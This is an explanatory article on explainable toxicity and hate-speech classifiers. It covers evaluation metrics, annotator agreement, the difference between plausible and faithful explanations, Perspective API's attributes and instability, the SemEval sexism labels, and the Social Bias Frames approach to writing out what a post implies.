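# Explainable toxicity detection: why classifiers that justify their labels are harder to build and to evaluate than plain ones

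## What a toxicity classifier outputs and what counts as an explanation

Toxicity detection is the automatic identification of rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful language in text. It includes detecting hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group. Online platforms use it to find comments that break their rules, and researchers use it to measure how people treat each other online. Much of the software consists of plain classifiers, which take in a text and return only a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or a score.

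An explainable classifier returns a reason along with its label. A score of 0.83 is little help to a moderator who has to confirm a removal, or to the person who wrote the post. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) also cites a legal motivation, the "right to explanation" in European data protection law. But a reason is a different kind of output from a label, and the usual methods for building and testing classifiers aren't designed to handle it.

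### Building and scoring a plain classifier

The procedure for building a toxicity classifier has changed much less over the past decade than the models, which have changed a great deal. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, using steps that are still typical. They began by collecting labeled examples. Only around 1% of comments on those pages are attacks, so they supplemented a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. At least ten crowd workers judged each of the resulting 115,737 comments, and by majority vote 11.7% were attacks.

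Wulczyn and colleagues then represented each comment by the short character sequences in it, which handle the odd spellings common in online profanity better than whole words do. They trained several simple models on these sequences, adjusting each model's internal numbers until its output came close to the annotators' labels. They split the data 3:1:1 into a set for training, a set for choosing among versions of the model, and a set held back for testing.

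The classifier gives every comment a score between 0 and 1, whose meaning depends on the training labels. If the model learned from majority votes, the score estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack. If it learned from vote shares (0.7 where seven annotators in ten saw an attack), the score estimates that share. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on vote shares produced the better classifier, even for predicting the majority vote. A score from a model that learned from neither deserves more caution. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that when a model with no training on the task scored comments' toxicity at 0.97, the average share of people who agreed was 0.49.

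Turning a score into a label requires a threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, the point at which false alarms and missed attacks are equal in number. The appropriate threshold varies with the data. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities around a genre of video game, tuned the threshold for Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service, to 0.28 for Weibo posts and 0.20 for Reddit posts.

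Testing then compares the classifier's labels with the annotators' labels on the held-out texts. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts on which the two match. Accuracy makes classifiers look better than they are when toxicity is rare. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) analyzes 1.25 million news comments, of which 7.6% count as toxic because at least half of their raters labeled them so. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 92.4% accurate on these comments.

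Researchers therefore prefer F1. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, sets out the standard formulas. Let TP be the number of toxic texts that the classifier flags, FP the number of harmless texts that it flags, and FN the number of toxic texts that it misses. Then

- precision P = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that are toxic;
- recall R = TP / (TP + FN), the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags;
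- F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.63 at their threshold. Annotators did not consider 37 of every hundred flagged comments to be attacks. Accuracy can be much higher than F1. On the Reddit posts in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, OpenAI's moderation service had an accuracy of 0.95 but a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 0.06, giving an F1 of 0.09. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each class, was 0.53 because it did very well on the harmless posts.

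F1 still depends on the threshold, but AUROC, another common measure, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, report both kinds of measure because of this difference. They also describe specialized classifiers as still being strong baselines for toxicity detection.

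None of these measures shows why a classifier flags a comment. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku, a language model they used as a labeler, flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when they replaced "you" with "they". Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without words like "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Yue and Vance needed over a million human-labeled comments, and experiments with rewritten ones, to establish this.

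### How far the annotators agree

Accuracy and F1 treat the annotators' labels as an answer key, but the key is itself the outcome of a vote. The usual measure of how solid that vote is goes by the name of Krippendorff's alpha. It corrects for the agreement that annotators would reach by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with two judges, Meg and Owen, and ten items. If we treat the items as comments, Meg calls two toxic and Owen calls four toxic, but only one comment is on both lists. They also agree that five comments are harmless, so they agree on six of the ten, and the observed disagreement is 0.4.

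The two judges gave 20 verdicts between them, 14 "harmless" and 6 "toxic". Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree only slightly more often than two people would if they assigned the same mix of verdicts at random.

Agreement in real toxicity data is better than that, but still modest. Wulczyn and colleagues report an alpha of 0.45, and Mathew and colleagues one of 0.46 for labels of hateful, offensive or normal. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, asked crowd workers several questions about each of 44,671 social media posts. Workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive, for an alpha of 0.51. They agreed 94% of the time on whether its author seemed to belong to the group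 that the post was about, but alpha was only 0.17. Almost every answer to that question was "no", so workers would agree most of the time even without any shared judgment. An F1 score computed against labels like these partly measures how well a classifier predicts the majority answer among annotators who often disagree.

### What an explanation can look like

*Social Bias Frames* also includes a useful example for comparing explanations, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Sap and colleagues call the sentence "arguably innocuous", and none of its words is toxic on its own. They say most listeners will object to the implication that women are less qualified. The sentence assumes that hiring more women would mean lowering standards.

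A plain classifier would return one number for this sentence, say 0.8. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human-written explanations and sorted them into highlights (parts of the input), free text, and structured explanations (which follow a prescribed pattern). For toxicity, it helps to separate four forms of explanation. In the table below, the finer labels and the implied meaning come from Sap and colleagues, and the rest is invented for illustration.

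| Form | What it might return for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Finer labels | offensive: yes; intended to offend: likely; lewd: no; group: women |
| Rationale | "lower our standards", "women" |
| Free-text explanation | The sentence implies that women are less qualified. |
| Chain of thought | The speaker opposes lowering standards. The speaker expects this to happen if more women are hired. That assumes women would not meet the present standards. Label: toxic. |

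Finer labels are the smallest step away from a plain classifier, since annotators can still vote on each one. They narrow down the objection to a sentence but don't fully state it. Someone who learns that the sentence is offensive and concerns women may still not see what is wrong with it.

A rationale is the set of words that a person or a model marks as the reason for a label. Rationales work well for insults, because the insulting word is both the evidence and the offense. They are awkward here because the marked words are harmless and the trouble lies in how they relate to each other, which marking cannot express. *xList-Hate* (2026) makes a similar general criticism of attribution methods, which score each word for its influence on a classifier's output. It argues that the results stay at the level of vocabulary and leave out abstract factors such as dehumanization or incitement.

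A free-text explanation can state what the sentence only implies, because it isn't limited to the words of the input. It also gives the writer of the post something to dispute. A manager might reply that the remark was about one hiring plan and assumed nothing about women in general, which is a better argument to have than whether a score of 0.8 is too high.

A chain of thought may contain the same sentences as a post-hoc free-text explanation, but the model writes it before the label rather than after it, and can use it in choosing the label. Even so, the label may not follow from the reasons. *xList-Hate* raises this doubt about systems in which a language model writes reasons and a second model, trained on those reasons, makes the decision, because the second model's internal workings may not preserve what the reasons meant.

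### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness as many researchers now use it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They stress that an explanation can have either property without the other.

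To illustrate both possibilities, suppose a classifier was trained on comments from a forum where posts opening with "we shouldn't" were nearly always hostile, and it learned this pattern. It gives a score of 0.8 to both the sentence about hiring women and "we shouldn't forget to water the plants".

Suppose we add a text generator trained on human-written explanations. For the first sentence, it produces "implies that women are less qualified". This explanation is plausible, because a moderator would accept it at once, but unfaithful, because it has nothing to do with how the classifier got to 0.8.

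Suppose instead that the system marks the words "we shouldn't" as its rationale. Deleting them lowers the score to 0.1, while deleting everything else leaves it at 0.8. A moderator would find this explanation absurd, but it is faithful, so it would show a developer what needs repair.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard explanations that are plausible but unfaithful as the dangerous ones. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If it doesn't, the judge trusts the prediction on false grounds. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is instead of whether it is faithful.

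### Two answer keys

Evaluators can score a label by counting how often it matches the annotators' vote, though that vote may be unreliable. They can judge an explanation by two standards. Plausibility is how well it matches human reasons, recorded as words that annotators marked or sentences that they wrote. Faithfulness is how well it matches whatever in the model's computation actually produced the label, but nobody has a reference account of that process. *CAuSE* (2025), which deals with classifiers that handle images together with text, uses human explanations as a proxy for this account, while conceding that they may not reflect how the classifier decides.

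The proxy fails most plainly when the classifier is wrong. *CAuSE* includes a meme that human annotators labelled not offensive but the classifier labelled offensive. A human explanation of the correct label cannot explain the classifier's mistake. The paper's system explained, in effect, that the meme promotes harmful stereotypes, and the paper counts this explanation as faithful because it fits the classifier's output. This is a weak test because an explanation can fit the output and still name the wrong cause, as the one about women's qualifications did above.

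Even when a classifier labels a post correctly, the words it relied on can differ from the words a human would mark as the reason for the label. Mathew and colleagues ran several models on one hateful post and used an attribution method to find the words that mattered most to each model's output. Models that gave the same correct label relied on different words, so no single human rationale could have been the reason behind all of their outputs. Another model relied on several of the words that the human annotator had marked but got the label wrong.

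*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) shows annotators a text with the marked words and the predicted label, and asks them to rate the marking from 1 to 5 for plausibility and again for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had already objected to this kind of rating. They argued that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so annotators' faithfulness ratings can only measure plausibility a second time. The objection seems right, because an annotator could not tell from a marked-up sentence about hiring that the classifier was reacting to "we shouldn't".

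The remaining option is to experiment on the model. Researchers remove the marked words and check whether the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check whether its confidence stays about the same (sufficiency). Both tests require an explanation made of words from the text. The free-text explanation "Women are less qualified" does not appear in the sentence about hiring standards, so there is nothing to remove, and explanations of this kind need some other test.

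When a system returns a reason along with a toxicity label, we need to ask how much work it takes to produce the reason, whether the reason reflects how the classifier reached the label, and how to score it.

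## Replacing one toxicity score with many labels

The usual methods for building and testing classifiers also work for finer labels. The extra work is mostly in annotation, because someone has to define the labels, keep them distinct and find enough examples of the rare ones.

### Perspective API and its attributes

Perspective API is the best-known service that scores a text on several attributes at once. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. It grew out of the collaboration with Wikimedia that produced Wulczyn and colleagues' attack classifier. A developer sends in a text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The main attribute is toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The other attributes include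 severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

The extra scores can change what a moderator does. Suppose two comments each score 0.85 for toxicity. One also scores 0.9 for threat, so somebody may be in danger. The other scores 0.9 for profanity and low on the remaining labels, so a moderator on an easygoing forum might leave it up.

The documentation of the *perspective package*, software for querying Jigsaw's service, describes several of these finer attributes as experimental, with less training data and less thorough testing than the main toxicity models. The attributes' definitions are only a line long. A threat, for example, "describes an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence against an individual or group". In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw never explained how the attributes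 differ, how they relate to toxicity as a whole, or whether the list is complete. The documentation doesn't establish that a high threat score is the reason for a high toxicity score, though it can look that way when the two appear together.

Most researchers who used Perspective ignored its finer scores and kept only the toxicity score, which they typically turned into a yes or no at a threshold they chose themselves. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 18 of them critiques. Of the rest, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 to filter training data for language models.

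### A yardstick that changed without notice

Jigsaw sensibly retrained Perspective from time to time, since slurs and coded language change, but it did not announce every update, and users could not call an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them in toxic ways. The collection came with Perspective scores from 2020. When they rescored the openings in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

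Some of the changes were clearly improvements. For example, "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 for toxicity in the published data and 0.11 in the new run. But some of the finer attributes were less stable than the main toxicity score. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far the scores would have to move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one, and found 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity, 0.189 for threat and 0.093 for profanity.

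Improving a toxicity classifier still spoils comparisons between old and new results. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, recorded toxicity results for 37 models as it added each one. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, and the main toxicity ranking changed in 24 places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, though its outputs were the same.

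Hartmann and colleagues argue that dependence on Perspective caused problems beyond unstable rankings. Developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to grade the models trained on that data. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes that dialect, and the grading can't reveal the loss because it repeats the error. Outsiders could measure such errors but not find their cause. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw had not documented who its annotators were, so even with another score from the same model, nobody outside could tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused the gap.

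Hartmann and colleagues also concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than competing tools.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore a text or check an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record.

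The available replacements share some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so its labels reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, but the model behind its "latest" label can change. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has categories for toxic, derogatory, insult and profanity, and their definitions closely follow Perspective's.

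### Ten questions and one scale

Perspective doesn't specify how insults, threats and its other categories combine into toxicity. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe their project, Measuring Hate Speech, in which they ask annotators ten questions about a comment and combine the answers into a single score. They compare the usual yes-or-no label for hate speech to a weather forecast that can only be "hot" or "cold".

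Annotators first rate a comment's sentiment, then say whether it is about a group defined by race, religion, gender or a similar trait. If it is, they rate how far the comment respects, insults, humiliates or dehumanizes the group, treats it as inferior, attacks or defends it, and calls for violence or genocide against it. The tenth question is whether the comment is hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues collected answers on 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and planned for four crowd workers to judge each.

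To combine the answers they used a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here a comment takes the place of the student, and the more hateful it is, the more of the questions it "passes". Because people judge the comments, the model also includes a term for the annotator:

log(p[k] / p[k−1]) = θ − δ − α − τ[k]

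- p[k] is the probability that the annotator chooses answer k to the question, and p[k−1] is the probability of the next lower answer;
- θ (theta) is the hatefulness of the comment;
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the question, which is high if only very hateful comments get a high answer;
- α (alpha, unrelated to Krippendorff's) is the severity of the annotator;
- τ[k] (tau) is the difficulty of the step from answer k−1 to answer k.

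A yes/no question has only one step, and we can set its τ to 0. The left side is then the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", and the formula becomes

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − α))

If a comment has hatefulness 1 and a question has difficulty 0, an annotator with severity 0.5 has a 0.62 chance of answering "yes", because the exponent uses 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. For an annotator with severity −0.5, the exponent uses 1.5 and the chance is 0.82. A severe annotator here is one who rarely says that a comment is hateful, just as a severe examiner rarely gives marks.

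If these two annotators answer independently, they will disagree about this comment 42% of the time, even though each applies the question consistently. Krippendorff's alpha would count that disagreement as unreliability, whereas the Rasch model predicts it and adjusts the comment's score for the annotators who rated it.

The difficulty term works the same way. Kennedy and colleagues estimated a difficulty of −0.94 for the question about insults and 3.11 for the one about genocide. If both were yes/no questions, an annotator of severity 0 would answer "yes" for our comment with probability 0.87 on the insult question and 0.11 on the genocide question.

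Estimating all these quantities together requires annotators whose work overlaps, so each worker judged 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. The median worker took 49 minutes and earned $7, or 35 cents for each judgment of a new comment and $1.40 for four such judgments. Kennedy and colleagues then excluded 3,524 of their 11,143 workers, mostly for signs of careless answering. Their correction cannot represent an annotator who is strict about racism but relaxed about sexism, because it gives each person a single severity. They leave tests for that kind of bias to later work.

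They then trained a classifier that predicts the answers to the ten questions from a comment's text and converts those answers into a score. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.117 on a scale that runs from about −8 to 5, compared with 1.078 for a version of the same network that predicted the score directly. Its mean absolute error was slightly lower than the direct version's. The classifier therefore lost almost no accuracy by giving its reasons in this form, and nearly all of the extra effort went into the survey.

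Kennedy and colleagues also tested Perspective against their scale, after a simple adjustment to make the scores comparable. Perspective's toxicity score had an error of 1.557. Its identity attack score had a larger error, 1.868, even though that attribute's definition is much closer to hate speech. Guessing the average gave an error of 2.061. The comparison favors Kennedy and colleagues' own models, which learned from their data, but it doesn't obviously favor one Perspective attribute over another.

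### Three levels of labels for sexism

Measuring Hate Speech puts comments on a line from less to more hateful. Another approach sorts them into kinds. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, ran a competition on the "explainable detection of online sexism" as part of SemEval, a series of shared challenges in language processing. Teams trained classifiers on the same 14,000 posts and submitted predictions for the same 4,000 test posts at up to three levels:

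- Task A asks whether a post is sexist.
- Task B sorts sexist posts into four categories: threats and incitement, derogation, animosity (subtle or implicit sexism), and prejudiced discussion, which denies discrimination or justifies it.
- Task C divides those categories into 11 narrower types, such as "descriptive attacks" and "backhanded gendered compliments".

The 20,000 posts, including 2,000 for development, came in equal parts from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Kirk and colleagues trained 19 annotators, all women, who had passed a 200-post screening test. They told the annotators to follow detailed guidelines instead of their personal views. Kennedy and colleagues, by contrast, had let annotators' views differ and measured the differences. Three annotators labeled each post. An expert decided the Task A label when the three were not unanimous, and the Task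 B or C label when no two of them agreed.

Kirk and colleagues also used Perspective's scores in choosing 7,000 of the 10,000 posts from each platform for this dataset, so the scores helped determine which sexist posts the new classifiers would learn from.

The table gives the best macro-F1 at each level, with two baselines that ignore the text.

| Task | Classes | Always choosing the largest class | Random guessing | Best system |
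|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sexist or not | 2 | 0.431 | 0.451 | 0.875 |
| B: category | 4 | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.733 |
| C: narrow type | 11 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.561 |

One reason for the drop is that finer labels leave fewer examples of each class. The training set has 3,398 sexist posts, but only 47 are of the type "condescending explanations or unwelcome advice". Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, so the 14 test posts of that type determine one eleventh of the Task C score, as much as the 205 descriptive attacks do. A system that got all 970 sexist test posts right except those 14 would have an accuracy of 98.6% but a macro-F1 of just under 0.91.

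The finer classes are also harder to tell apart. The ten best systems often confused descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes. Both generalize about women, and they differ in whether the generalization is openly negative. The systems also confused aggressive attacks with casual uses of gendered insults, which can contain the same words. Kirk and colleagues say they can't fully separate this confusion from the effect of uneven class sizes.

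The three scores are not directly comparable, however, because a system that always gives the same answer scores differently in each task. In Task A, a system that always answers "not sexist" has an F1 of 0.862 for that class and 0 for the other, for an average of 0.431. In Task C, a system that always answers "descriptive attacks" has an F1 of 0.349 for that class and 0 for the other ten, for an average of 0.032.

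There is no single right way to correct for this. The best system covered 77% of the distance between random guessing and a perfect score for Task A, 65% for Task B and 53% for Task C, so by this measure performance still falls, though less steeply. We could instead divide the best score by the score for random guessing, which gives 1.9, 3.0 and 8.9 and makes Task C the greatest success. The first correction seems closer to what a moderator cares about, since it measures how much error remains.

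Tasks B and C are also easier than real use in one respect, because their test sets contain only sexist posts. A deployed system would first have to find those posts, and it would attach a type of sexism to every harmless post it flagged.

### Texts that fit several labels, and texts near the line

Task C allows exactly one type per post. More recently, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether one type is enough for a harmful text in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*. They give three labels to the example "I hate my neighbor and want to harm him without getting caught": hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraudulent or deceptive activity. They had ten experts label 15,063 texts from existing datasets with every category that applied, out of 15. After majority voting, the texts had 24,034 labels, an average of 1.6 each.

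If a dataset records only one of those labels, a classifier that also finds the second is penalized for a correct answer. This may explain some of the confusion between neighboring types in Task C. Full labeling is expensive, so Kou and colleagues fully labeled only the validation and test texts. For the 88,762 training texts, experts picked the single most salient category, and an algorithm added other likely categories based on similar texts.

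Even so, detection was poor. Kou and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is 1 if the classifier ranks all the texts in each category above all the texts outside it. Their detector reached 0.50 on users' prompts, 0.31 on language models' replies and 0.21 on posts from HateXplain. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.30, 0.27 and about 0.15 without training on the task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because Kou and colleagues reduced its output to a yes or no for each category, which leaves little to rank, while their own detector produced graded scores.

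Other developers have added grades of severity. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models, which screen the prompts and replies of AI systems. They label a text safe, controversial or unsafe and name a category of harm. A text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or the policy in force. An operator can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

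Few training texts carried the middle label, so the team created more. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one flagged texts more readily than the other. Each pair then labeled the half it had not seen, and the team labeled a text "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks a text as borderline because models disagreed about it, whereas Kennedy and colleagues' severity term comes from differences between people. The label can help an operator decide which texts to send to a human reviewer, but it doesn't show the reviewer what makes a text borderline.

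The grades show how much benchmarks differ on where harm begins. On ToxicChat, a set of English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis, another such set, it has 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The team reports an average of 90.0 over seven such benchmarks, but it chose the better mode for each one. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, which is what an operator who has to choose one mode in advance should expect. That is slightly below the 87.0 of an earlier guard model, PolyGuard.

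For toxicity, Qwen3Guard's categories are coarser than Perspective's attributes. Its "unethical acts" category covers insults, threats, harassment and hate speech, together with misinformation and defamation. A classifier can therefore have many categories and still give a moderator little detail about the one kind of harm they have to deal with.

### Whether a finer label explains the decision

Kirk and colleagues treat a post's category and narrower type as the explanation of why it is sexist. Given the sentence from Social Bias Frames about lowering standards to hire more women, a classifier might choose "descriptive attack", a type that includes negative generalizations about women's abilities, or "supporting systemic discrimination against women as a group". The writer would learn more from either label than from "sexist", and might reply differently to each, but neither label states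 what the sentence assumes about women. Social Bias Frames comes closer because it combines labels like these with a written statement of what the post implies.

A finer label is also useful only if it is correct. With a macro-F1 of 0.56, even the best Task C system would often assign the wrong type to a sexist post. A user whose post gets the wrong type will contest it, perhaps successfully, and the moderator will then have to defend a correct decision about the post after giving the wrong reason for it.

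Whether the label is faithful depends on how the system produces it. Suppose a developer uses one model to decide whether a post is sexist and a second, separately trained model to choose the type. The type cannot have led to the first decision, because the first model never used it. It is a post-hoc explanation, though it may be plausible. Perspective's users similarly had no account of how its threat score related to its toxicity score.

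When Kennedy and colleagues' classifier calculates the score from its ten predicted answers, we can change the answer about dehumanization, recalculate and see exactly how much the score moves. Few explanations of toxicity scores can be tested for faithfulness so directly. But the test covers only the last step, from answers to score. The ten answers are smaller decisions, each as unexplained as a plain classifier's label. If the network wrongly answers that a comment dehumanizes immigrants, a moderator can see the error but not its cause. Systems that derive the label from a written policy use the same strategy, with rules instead of survey questions.

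Using many labels is often worthwhile because people can check small decisions more easily. Whether a comment compares a group to animals is a narrower question than whether it is hateful, and a moderator can usually settle it by reading the comment. To check these decisions, people need to see the individual answers along with the score. In a Rasch model with a fixed set of questions and a single annotator, the score depends only on the total of the answers, so a comment with a strong insult and no dehumanization can get the same score as one with strong dehumanization and no insult.

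Finer labels can help developers even when the classifier doesn't output them. Kirk and colleagues used the human labels to sort the roughly 100 sexist posts that all ten of the best Task A systems missed. Animosity made up 41% of the misses and threats only 9%, which they attribute to threats being more explicit. But threats also make up 9% of all the sexist posts in the test set, so the systems missed them about as often as the average sexist post. Derogation was the easiest category to catch relative to its share of the data, with 47% of the posts and 34% of the misses. Prejudiced discussion was the hardest, with 10% of the posts and 16% of the misses. A developer with a limited budget could use these figures, which the Task A score of 0.875 doesn't provide, to decide which examples to collect next.

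## Social Bias Frames: writing out what a post implies

Sap and colleagues asked people to label posts and write out what each post implies, then trained a language model to do both.

### The frame and the corpus

A Social Bias Frame is a form with seven fields, two of which take free text. The table shows the form completed for the sentence about hiring women, with Krippendorff's alpha for each field.

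| Field | Possible answers | The hiring sentence | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | yes, maybe, no | yes | 0.51 |
| Intended to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | probably | 0.46 |
| Lewd | yes, maybe, no | no | 0.62 |
| Aimed at a group | yes, no | yes | 0.48 |
| Which group | free text | women | 0.50 |
| Implied statement | free text | women are less qualified | not reported |
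| Author belongs to the group | yes, maybe, no | no | 0.17 |

Intent has its own field because people can offend without meaning to. The last field is included because a joke about women can come across differently when a woman makes it. The sentence doesn't reveal who wrote it, so the "no" in that row assumes a male author.

Annotators answered the question about groups only if they thought a post might be offensive. If the post was aimed at a group, they named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes that the post relied on. They were instructed to use simple phrases, such as "women are" plus an adjective, and not to copy from the post.

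The 44,671 posts come from sources likely to contain offensive material: Reddit forums for cruel jokes, a collection of microaggressions (slights that are often unintended), older Twitter datasets, and sites popular with white supremacists. Three annotators judged each post. The annotations contain 34,333 different pairs of a group and an implied statement, covering 1,414 groups. The annotators lived in the United States or Canada and 82% of them were white, so the statements reflect what mostly white North American readers thought the posts implied.

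Agreement is moderate for most fields and low for the last, because its answers are lopsided. There is no agreement figure for the implied statement, which is the main purpose of the annotation, and annotators could differ widely on it. In one joke, a teacher calls a Black pupil a disgrace to his race for missing the bin with a paper ball. Annotators wrote, among other things, that the joke implies Black people are good at basketball and that they do not take things seriously.

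### One model for the whole frame

Sap and colleagues built their main system on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that continues a text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. They turned every completed frame into a single sequence: the post, the answers on lewdness, offensiveness, intent and group targeting, the name of the group, the implied statement, and finally the in-group answer. Training then minimized

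loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(w[i] | w[0], …, w[i−1])

N is the length of the sequence, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct item w[i] given all the items before it. The loss is small when p is high at every step. Fields that annotators left blank, such as the group for a harmless post, add nothing to the loss.

The order of the fields affects whether the explanation is faithful. GPT-2 predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the words "women are less qualified" cannot have influenced the answer "offensive", which comes earlier. The implied statement is therefore a post-hoc explanation, even though the same model writes it in the same pass.

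The model could also contradict itself, for example by labeling a post inoffensive and then naming the group that the post offends. Nothing forced its output to be consistent, even though all the frames it was trained on were. With greedy decoding, the model picks the likeliest item at each step and never revises earlier choices.

Suppose, to simplify, that the model judges two fields separately. It gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.55 and "aimed at a group" a probability of 0.9. Choosing the likelier answer each time produces the contradiction. Constrained decoding compares only the combinations that the form allows:

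- offensive and aimed at a group: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405
- offensive but not aimed at a group: 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045
- not offensive and not aimed at a group: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055

The program picks the first combination, so the label changes to "offensive". In Sap and colleagues' version, the program recomputes the label probabilities after the model has written its text, so the implied statement can in principle affect the label. In practice, the F1 score for offensiveness on the test posts was 78.8 both with and without the constraint.

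The model did about as well on intent (78.6) and lewdness (80.7), but worse on whether a post was aimed at a group (69.9). It never identified an in-group author in the test posts.

### What word overlap measures

The model's implied statements scored 52.2 on BLEU and 46.5 on ROUGE-L, both out of 100. These metrics, borrowed from machine translation and summarization, count the words an output shares with human-written references.

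ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both the output and the reference in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the output, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and ROUGE-L is the F1 of the two. The version of BLEU used here takes the geometric mean of two shares, the share of the output's words that occur in the reference and the share of its adjacent word pairs that do. It lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

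Against the reference "women are less qualified", three possible outputs would score as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Output | Does it explain the post? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| women are less emotional | no | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| women are bad | barely | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| female candidates cannot do the job | yes | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer shares three of its four words with the reference, in the same order, while the right answer shares none. Any output that begins with "women are" matches half of the reference, so a model can earn a good part of the score by naming the right group and following the template. Extra references help, because one annotator might have written about "female candidates", but then the score depends on which phrasings the annotators happened to choose.

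A BLEU of 52.2 therefore doesn't mean that the model was right about half the time, and comparing it with the F1 of 78.8 reveals little about which task is harder. Constrained decoding raised BLEU to 52.6 but lowered ROUGE-L to 44.9, so whether it helped depends on which overlap metric is used.

Reading the outputs is more informative. Sap and colleagues found that the model tended to produce a generic stereotype about the group a post mentioned instead of the one the post implied. For the joke about the paper ball, it wrote "black people are trash", perhaps because "trash" occurs in the post. For a complaint about all-female casts, it found no implication. The model did well when the post and the implied statement used similar words, as in an insult to liberals. Sap and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common each kind of error was.

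### Coded language

ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, objected that 31% of the posts in Sap and colleagues' corpus are questions that set up a mean joke. They wanted the kind of hate speech that organized groups write in public, so they started with tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and removed those with openly hateful or profane words. One of the remaining tweets says in mock horror that "Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". They read this as insinuating that the company hires only foreigners or, really, only people who aren't white.

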